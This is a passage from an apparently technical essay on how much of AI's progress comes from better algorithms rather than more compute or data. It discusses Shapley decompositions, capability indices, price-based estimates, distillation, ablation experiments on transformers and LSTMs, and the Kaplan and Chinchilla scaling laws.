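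For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu divided the improvement between algorithms, compute and data by averaging each one's contribution over the six orders in which the three can be added. Algorithms' share is highest, at 71 per cent, for the step from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a later image classifier trained on no more data. It is lowest, at 25 per cent, for the step from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a newer classifier trained on far more images. Compute's share is roughly 30 to 50 per cent, and data's is up to 28 per cent. Epoch AI summarises the split as about 45 per cent each for compute and algorithms and 10 per cent for data.

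Algorithms have a larger share of the credit in images than in language, but the gap is smaller than the two ranges suggest because they measure somewhat different things. Ho and colleagues count growth in datasets as part of scaling, so their scaling figure for language should be compared with the combined share of compute and data for images, which is between 29 and 75 per cent. The shares also depend on how much developers happened to scale up between the chosen models. The rates of progress in the two fields were nearly the same.

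### Why the split in effective compute looks different

Ho and colleagues also give a simpler breakdown, in which compute supplied slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute since 2014. Using the rounded numbers in their text, compute's share is 58 per cent. The chart in the NeurIPS version shows compute growing 17-million-fold instead of a million-fold, which raises the share to 62 per cent, closer to their description. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also gives the result as 7 orders of magnitude from compute and more than 4 from algorithms.

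In the preprint, scaling gets 81 per cent of the credit for the step from the 2012 network to GPT-3, well above two-thirds. One reason is that the effective-compute picture counts every order of magnitude equally, whereas in the fitted formula some improve predicted performance more than others.

The preprint's exponents are 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data, so a tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the parameter error by 14.5 per cent, while a tenfold increase in data shrinks the data error by 8.8 per cent. Nearly all the estimated algorithmic progress comes from better use of data, so it acts through the smaller exponent. A tenfold gain in effective compute from algorithms therefore lowers the loss less than a tenfold gain from a larger model.

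Accounting for this raises scaling's share from 58 to 65 per cent in a rough calculation. Suppose the million-fold growth in compute comes from a thousand-fold increase in parameters and a thousand-fold increase in data, the two error terms are about equal, and the whole 22,000-fold gain from algorithms counts as extra data. Weighting each order of magnitude by its exponent then gives 3 × 0.068 + 3 × 0.040 = 0.324 for scaling and 4.34 × 0.040 = 0.174 for algorithms.

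The rest of the gap must come mainly from the choice of models. The effective-compute picture uses the average growth of compute across the field, but GPT-3 was exceptionally large for its time. Measuring data by dataset size may also add to scaling's share. If an early model made 50 passes over a small dataset and a later one made a single pass over a large one, dataset size would grow by 50 times as much as the number of tokens processed in training.

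Neither picture is more correct. Orders of magnitude of effective compute measure how much extra compute algorithms were worth. The Shapley shares divide credit for predicted performance on a few text datasets, and they depend more heavily on the weakly estimated split between better use of data and better use of parameters.

### What a share depends on

In the published tables, the split depends most on which models are compared. When the older model is the 2018 transformer, algorithms get 7 per cent of the credit if the newer model is GPT-3 and 13 per cent if it is Gopher, a later model from DeepMind. When GPT-3 is compared with the 2012 network instead, the algorithms' share rises to 19 per cent.

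The split can also depend on the scale used to measure performance. In the worked example, algorithms get 42 per cent of the credit when the measure is loss, 40 per cent when it is the logarithm of loss, and 50 per cent when it is perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss. Algorithms and compute together reduce perplexity from about 22,000 to 2.7. Algorithms alone would reduce it to 54 and compute alone to 12, so whichever comes first gets more than 99 per cent of the credit, and averaging the two orders gives each almost exactly half.

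This example exaggerates the effect. A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 22,000 items in the usual WikiText-2 vocabulary would score a perplexity of 22,000, and even the early models in Ho and colleagues' data did much better. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and no share moved by more than about three percentage points.

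In other settings the scale makes more difference. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares Shapley values for the log-odds, the probability and the final yes-or-no decision of the same statistical model, and reports disagreements between them. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use log-odds for scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and argue that splitting the raw score would bias the result. Log-odds suit their formula because the causes add up on that scale. But a reader who cares about how many questions a model gets right may still want to divide that number, and would then have to choose how to handle the overlap.

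Changing the list of causes changes the shares, even if everything else stays the same. Suppose we split the million-fold growth in compute in the worked example into two causes, a thousand-fold growth in parameters and a thousand-fold growth in data. The loss still falls from 10 to 1, and algorithms are still ten thousand times more efficient. But algorithms now come first in a third of the orders instead of half, and their share drops from 42 to 39 per cent.

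Mertens and colleagues studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Besides compute and shared algorithmic progress, they included the developer's identity and the peculiarities of each model as factors. Shared progress gets only 3 to 10 per cent of the credit, depending on the sample. Developers' own methods get 14 to 34 per cent, and the peculiarities of individual models get 32 to 47 per cent. Gains that Ho and colleagues would attribute to algorithms can fall into any of these categories.

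Mertens and colleagues also divided up the differences in score between all the models in the sample, many of which came out at about the same time. The models near the top of the range used 1,300 times as much compute as those near the bottom. A general improvement in algorithms over time can't explain why two models from the same month differ, so its share is bound to be small in such a sample. A small share is compatible with fast progress, since by the same regression, shared algorithmic improvements made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last thirds of the period.

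When Mertens and colleagues instead compared two leading models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, scaling received about 116 per cent of the credit. The gain between the two models was 2.5 in log-odds. Scaling contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3, while the effect of the individual models was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than its size, date and developer would predict. Scaling's share exceeds 100 per cent because this last effect is negative. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

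Any weakness in the fitted formula also affects the shares. Between the preprint and the NeurIPS version, algorithms' share rose from 25 to 33 per cent for the step from the 2012 network to GPT-2, and from 19 to 24 per cent for the step to GPT-3. The shares for most other pairs hardly changed. The models in each pair were the same, so the changes come from refitting the formula. The selection bias that Whitfill describes would carry over too, so if the regression overstates or understates how much data lowers the loss, the Shapley values will do the same.

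### Why a share of the credit is not a counterfactual

Algorithms' Shapley share can differ from the fraction of progress that would have been lost without them. In a variant of the worked example, compute again grows a million-fold, but algorithmic efficiency improves only 20-fold. The loss falls from 10 to 1.86, and algorithms' Shapley share is 20 per cent. If compute had grown just as much but algorithms had not improved, the loss would have fallen to 2.51, so the improvement would have been only 8 per cent smaller.

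The Shapley share is larger because it averages this 8 per cent with the 32 per cent that algorithms contribute when they come first. The lower figure is the relevant one for a world with all the compute but no algorithmic progress. But the lack of progress would look much more serious when measured in compute, because developers would have needed 20 times as much to reach a loss of 1.86 with the old algorithms.

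Even the 8 per cent figure holds only if developers would have bought the same amount of compute. Worse models might have attracted less investment. If compute had grown only ten-thousand-fold as a result, the loss would have fallen only to 3.98, and 26 per cent of the improvement would have been missing. The same 20 per cent Shapley share is therefore compatible with missing out on well under or well over 20 per cent of the improvement. The Shapley value can't be used to tell which is right, because it doesn't account for how investors and researchers would have reacted.

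Better algorithms can also make extra compute more useful. Ho and colleagues note that their estimate for the transformer may be too low if its design made it easier for developers to use more compute. In that case, some of the progress credited to scaling depends on an algorithmic idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes compute and algorithms as tightly coupled, and finds that the benefits of algorithmic progress may require growing compute. The preferred formula leaves out these links because it gives an efficiency gain the same value at every scale.

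The calculation also depends on predicting the performance of a model that nobody trained. To change one cause at a time between the 2012 network and GPT-3, it has to estimate how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with GPT-3's parameters and data. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that swapping old values for new ones in this way tends to produce unrealistic inputs, and Erdil and Besiroglu caution that their own formula may fail far from the data. A 2012 network at the scale of GPT-3 is very far from the data, yet the prediction for it helps determine the share.

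The shares are even less informative about timing, because a Shapley value depends only on where each cause starts and ends. In the original example, algorithms get 42 per cent of the credit whether the ten-thousand-fold gain in efficiency arrives in the first year of a decade or the last, even though the early gain would give developers far better models nine years sooner.

One also cannot rerun the calculation with an earlier date for a particular idea, because the formula includes the publication dates of models but not the ideas behind them. Moving the invention of the transformer from 2017 to 2015 would change nothing in the formula unless it also changed the size, data or results of the models that researchers later published.

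## Estimates from recent models and broad capability scores

The perplexity regressions cover models up to 2023, the year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Pre-training loss misses most of what post-training has added since then, so estimates for newer models need a broader measure of performance. A single benchmark, or standard set of questions or tasks, is informative only over a narrow range of ability. For example, OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its later reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

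### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Anson Ho, the first author, also led the 2024 regression study. The new paper gives each model one capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point.

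The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. Two models don't need scores on the same tests, as long as enough other models link those tests. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83 and 93 per cent on WinoGrande, but 4 and 50 per cent on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3. The same gap in capability can therefore produce a small or large gap in scores, depending on the benchmark.

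Although the fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, the capability of the best models rises in a nearly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a scale with larger numbers, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166.

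A single number can't describe everything a model does. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Developers may also train for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies advertise with ones they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the advertised benchmarks, which equals two or three months of progress, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

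### From capability scores to a yearly efficiency gain

To separate algorithms from compute, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained per unit of ln F, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer could have achieved the same improvement with compute alone by raising ln F by Δb/k. This gives:

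yearly efficiency gain = e^(Δb/k)

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. The researchers had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models by subtracting k × ln F from C. Among models that set new capability records, excluding those known to have learned from a larger model, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

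As a rough check, fivefold yearly growth in training compute would add 0.27 units of capability (0.168 × ln 5). Adding the 0.30 from algorithms gives 0.57, close to the measured 0.55. By this estimate, compute and algorithms contributed about equally.

This method partly avoids the selection bias that Whitfill found in the earlier regressions. A large Llama model doesn't have better algorithms than a small one from the same family, so comparing them measures the effect of compute alone. But k depends on 12 models from one company.

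The result is very sensitive to k. When k is lower, compute explains less of the rise in capability, so Δb is larger, and each unit of b is also worth more compute. The first Llama family has a k of 0.18, which implies a 5× gain per year. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies 4×, and Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20×. With statistical uncertainty included, the results range from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

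They also tried several other methods:

| Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, record-setting models (main result) | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| k from Llama families, models with the highest b for their time | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| k from model families, distilled models included | 5 | 2 to 40 |
| k from all models, record-setting models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, models with the highest b for their time | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
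| One regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Cheapest models at a fixed capability | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |

Most of the disagreement comes from k. The researchers got a k of 0.22 by fitting one line to all the models. This is probably too high, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so k includes some of the effect of those algorithms. Adding the release date to the regression lowers k to about 0.12, judging by the published results, and raises the estimated gain to 20 times a year. But compute and release date rise together, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects.

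### The cheapest model at each capability level

The last method in the table applies the fixed-target approach of the older studies to capability scores. It needs no estimate of k. Ho and colleagues take a narrow band of capability, such as 0.8 to 1.1, and find the first model in it, then each later model in the band that used less compute than any before it. A line fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute over time shows how fast the requirement fell.

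The method is easy to follow, but each line depends on a handful of models. The band from 0.9 to 1.2 gives a gain of 3 times a year, while the band from 1.2 to 1.5 gives 400 times. Short gaps between models can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

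Aaron Scher used a similar method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score in a series, he found the models that scored at least that high with less compute than any earlier model that did, and fitted a line through them.

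The median line gives a gain of 16 times a year. An average that gives more weight to the scores Scher considered better measured is 57, which he rounds to 60. These gains correspond to halving times of 2.9 and 2 months. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

His analysis illustrates such a gain with two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small reasoning model that did better with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or one eleventh as much. That is equivalent to a reduction in training compute of about 47-fold per year. However, the smaller model generated about seven times as much text to answer the same benchmark questions, so the extra compute needed to run it offset part of the saving in training.

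A critic objected that Scher's result depended largely on two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Many people believe that their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, almost any competent developer can match it with far less compute, so the trend line for the compute needed falls steeply. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with much less estimated compute. The gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies rather than a tenfold improvement in algorithms within a week.

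Scher reran the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause but still thought the method unreliable, because results for individual scores ranged from almost no progress to a gain of many thousandfold per year.

The rerun resolves the narrow objection but leaves other problems. Four of Scher's lines start with GPT-4, although weaker models, probably trained with less compute, had already reached at least the lowest of the four lines' scores. Those models are missing from his data because they lack either a compute estimate or a score on the index. Newer models may also score higher because developers trained them for the benchmarks or because benchmark questions leaked into the training data.

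Scher and the critic disagreed less about what the same measurement would show next. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model, and the critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold. The critic expected even the 13-fold figure to overstate algorithmic progress.

### Progress at the frontier and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the best models can do with a given amount of compute. Scher aimed to measure catch-up progress. Ho and colleagues' main method comes closer to measuring frontier progress, because it estimates how much more compute the record-setting models would have needed with older algorithms.

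Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is possible, and often know roughly how the leader reached it. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. According to Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Public benchmarks may understate the gap, though. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones.

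Followers can also use distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student often learns more per FLOP than it would from ordinary text. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of BERT's training compute.

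Suppose training the teacher took 100 units of compute and training the student took 3. Counting only the student's compute, this would look like a 33-fold efficiency gain. But the student depends on the teacher, so a developer starting from nothing would need 103 units, plus whatever the teacher used to generate its outputs. The student's training method saves compute for someone who already has access to a teacher, but it doesn't let the developer of the best model reach a new level of capability with the same compute.

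Whether to count distillation depends on the question. Scher includes it because existing models help developers train later ones, and it also belongs in estimates of how soon a dangerous capability will spread. Including it is misleading in a forecast of the frontier. In practice, distillation is hard to exclude because companies often don't disclose it, and Ho and colleagues think even o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. When they included the models they had classed as distilled, their estimate changed only from 6 to 5 times a year. This suggests that known distillation doesn't explain their result, but it is weak evidence about undisclosed cases.

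### Estimates from the price of running models

Prices offer a way around the missing data on training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score/(1 − score)) + β₂ × t

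The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price falls over time, t, for a given score. The main analysis leaves out any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year (90 per cent interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). Some of this decline comes from companies cutting their profit margins. To reduce that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any provider can offer, so competition should keep their prices near cost. For these models, the price fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics problems. The researchers then divided both figures by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, since the cost of a given amount of chip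 performance falls by about 30 per cent a year. This leaves an algorithmic gain of about 3-fold a year on both tests.

The intervals around these two results run from about 1.5 to 7 and from 1.4 to 8. The results depend even more on which models are included. Including all open-weight models, rather than only those that improved on earlier ones in price or score, gives an adjusted gain of 1.9 times a year on the mathematics test and a slight rise in cost on GPQA Diamond.

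The figure of 3 matches the best-known estimate from the perplexity regressions, but it measures the efficiency of running models, not training them. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which makes it cheap to run but expensive to train for its size. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in price to distillation, which trains small models on the outputs of larger ones. As the largest models improve, the small ones improve too, and reach performance that used to require a large model. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

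### Ho's survey and best guess

Comparing two models gives another estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token.

The researchers converted this difference into an efficiency gain by using earlier GPT models without reasoning training to estimate how MMLU scores rise with compute. Epoch AI's newsletter reports the result as 2 to 5 times a year, or about 30 to 3,000 times over five years. Because the two models used similar amounts of compute, the result doesn't depend on separating growth in compute from the passage of time. But it is based on only one pair of models and one benchmark, and larger models may have helped to train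 the newer one.

Ho surveys the whole literature in the same newsletter essay, from February 2026. The estimates that mostly reflect pre-training have central values between 3 and 20 times a year, with intervals ranging from about 1.1 to 300. The lower estimates include the 2024 regressions and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

Figures for post-training are scarcer. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but that is the effect of one innovation, not a yearly rate. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3 times a year for post-training without explaining it.

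Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability, counting all training compute, falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is a halving time of 3.6 months, with a range of about 2 to 12 months. He emphasises that this is a personal judgement that could easily change. The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks, because several of them use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and an error in those estimates would affect all of these methods.

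If efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in model design alone could explain such a gain, which is one reason he attributes so much of it to better data. He also points to innovations that save more compute at larger scales.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a more recent and much lower figure of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He combines the price-based estimate with three estimates from training. He wants to know how many AI researchers a company could run on a fixed stock of chips, so he relies mainly on the efficiency of running models, and his lower figure therefore doesn't refute Ho's guess. He uses the result to ask whether AI research could keep speeding up without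 more chips or people, and finds that uncertainty about efficiency affects the answer more than all his other inputs combined.

### Missing figures for compute

The largest gap in the compute data is post-training, because most public estimates cover only pre-training, while benchmark scores reflect both stages. Any extra compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning therefore gets counted as algorithmic progress. If post-training compute grew over two years from almost nothing to as much as pre-training, the newest models would have used twice their recorded compute. A measured algorithmic gain of 10 times a year, or 100 times over the two years, would then really be 50 times, or about 7 times a year.

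Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of models in his data, which would make the error small. But he considers Grok 4 an exception, and the share may be growing at the leading companies. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Without compute figures for that training, nobody can tell how much of the acceleration came from efficiency.

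For closed models, even the pre-training compute figures are often guesses or missing. Anthropic has said that public estimates of its models' compute have typically been too high. The estimated yearly gain would not change if every year's compute were overestimated by the same factor. But if the overestimates have grown over time, recent models are more efficient than they appear, and estimates of algorithmic progress that use these compute figures are too low.

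A model's score also depends on how much compute it uses to answer questions. In Gundlach and colleagues' main GPQA Diamond analysis, scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test stayed the same. The difference was much smaller on the mathematics problems. Capability scores often come from a model's highest reasoning setting, so some of the measured gain in training efficiency comes from extra compute used to answer questions.

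Figures for training compute also leave out the compute used in experiments. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

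## Experiments that retrain old and new methods side by side

A researcher can avoid the selection bias in estimates from published models by training models with an old method and a new one and measuring the compute each needs to reach the same performance. The researcher, rather than the developer, then decides how much compute each method gets. Almost nobody can afford to repeat a frontier training run with outdated methods, so these experiments use small models, and their results may not hold for large ones.

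### The 44-fold fall for image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, set the pattern for this kind of study. They trained a copy of AlexNet, which had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of test images. They then worked out how much compute newer classifiers needed to reach the same accuracy:

compute = FLOP per image × images per pass × number of passes

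A pass is one run through the whole training set. EfficientNet-b0, a classifier from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which is where their 16-month doubling time comes from. (The figures for EfficientNet came from its developers.) The formula also shows where each saving came from:

| Model | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
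| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute per pass as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it still came out ahead.

Hernandez and Brown did little tuning, and some minor choices had large effects. With the usual schedule, many models reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, when the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, dropped tenfold. Lowering it smoothly often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 but made no meaningful difference to the models' final accuracy. AlexNet itself had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

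Hernandez and Brown worried that their result depended on the chosen target, so they also tried a harder one, the accuracy of a later classifier called ResNet-50. The doubling time was 17 months, almost the same as for the first target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by Erdil and Besiroglu, later found big differences between targets and criticised the result for depending on the choice.

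Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold estimate was probably too low. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems, and those systems might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown suggested fitting scaling laws to old methods to calculate how much compute those methods would have needed to reach results that are too expensive to reproduce.

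### Removing innovations from a small transformer

Hans Gundlach, who also led the study of prices, and his colleagues did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025. They wanted to know which innovations could account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. A year later, they revised many of the paper's figures.

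The first experiments were ablations. Each one replaced a single component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older version, retrained the model and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version of the model could reach. The learning rate was retuned for each version.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
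| AdamW instead of SGD (procedures for adjusting the parameters) | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (functions applied inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Together, the innovations the team tested account for a factor of less than 10 at this scale, far below 22,000. The team estimates from other papers that the innovations it didn't test add another factor of less than 10, so the total for small models is below 100.

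### Why the separate gains don't multiply

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement make a sixfold one. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. For the step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

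They call the gains sub-multiplicative and attribute this to modern components working best together. A Model T engine may perform worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, so testing it there could make you overestimate how much better modern engines are. Similarly, suppose two changes do nothing separately but double efficiency when combined. Removing either one from the finished model loses the full factor of 2, so multiplying the two ablation results gives 4 instead of 2. In an extreme case, Hernandez and Brown had been unable to get ShuffleNet to learn at all without batch normalisation. Taken literally, that ablation would make the gain infinite.

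The evidence for sub-multiplicative gains is weaker than the two comparisons suggest. The step from the LSTM to the retro transformer accounts for a factor of 6.1 in the predicted gains (21.7 divided by 3.55) and 5.9 in the measured gains (7.9 divided by 1.33), so nearly all of the second discrepancy repeats the first. The size of the discrepancy also depends on how the team analyzes its results. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted through models of many sizes. When the team compares individual training runs instead, the gain from the four changes is 2.7, only about a quarter below the predicted 3.55.

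### LSTMs and transformers at different scales

If the gains are small in small models, they may be larger in big ones. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters. All the models learned from the same collection of web text. The team then fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

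L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

| Model type | Coefficient A | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The 1.9 is the irreducible loss, which the team assumes is the same for all three types. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) supports this assumption with its finding that LSTMs and transformers had the same irreducible loss on speech.

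The exponents matter most, because a higher one means that loss falls faster as compute grows. Let C₁ be the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C₂. Setting the two curves equal gives:

C₁/C₂ = constant × C₂^(b/a − 1)

Here a is the LSTM's exponent and b is the transformer's. If the two were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. With a = 0.067 and b = 0.093, the power is 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. By these curves, a modern transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about 6 times as much compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the factor is about 15.

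The transformer's benefit therefore depends on scale. The modern and retro transformers have nearly the same scaling exponent, so the later refinements save about the same fraction of compute at every size the team tested. Switching from SGD to AdamW also barely changed the exponent.

This comparison is fair only if the team trained the LSTMs and transformers equally well. They tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes for every type of model, but took most of the other LSTM settings from a recipe published in 2017. That recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. Removing dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using roughly eight times as much compute, which is about the size of the entire measured gap between LSTMs and transformers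 at a loss of 5.3.

The team also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer ones at every size. But they found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, whereas many researchers have spent years tuning transformers. They accept that better settings could narrow the gap or change how fast it grows.

Careful tuning has shrunk other published gains. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested newer optimizers whose developers had reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. With every optimizer properly tuned, the best speed-ups were 1.3 to 1.4 times for models with under a billion parameters and only 1.1 times for a model with 1.2 billion. These gains shrink as models get larger, whereas the gains discussed earlier grow.

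### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

Developers can also gain efficiency by dividing the same compute differently. Training compute, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with fixed compute a larger model must train on less text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed an influential rule for this split in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) summarises it, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. A developer with ten times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

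In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and reached a different conclusion, that parameters and tokens should grow equally, each as the square root of compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) checked this guidance and found that it holds up well.

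In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues worked out why the first rule was wrong. Using more than 900 training runs, they reproduced the rule and then corrected its method one step at a time. On one dataset, their exponent for the number of parameters started at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the compute used by the model's last layer, which is a large part of the total for small models. It fell to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually, because the original warm-up was too long for small models. After they tuned the optimizer's settings for each model size, it matched Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 0.50.

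The long warm-up and untuned settings hurt the performance of small models much more than that of large ones, which distorted the exponent. Something similar could have happened with Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs.

To estimate the benefit of the better rule, Gundlach and colleagues used a formula instead of an experiment. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

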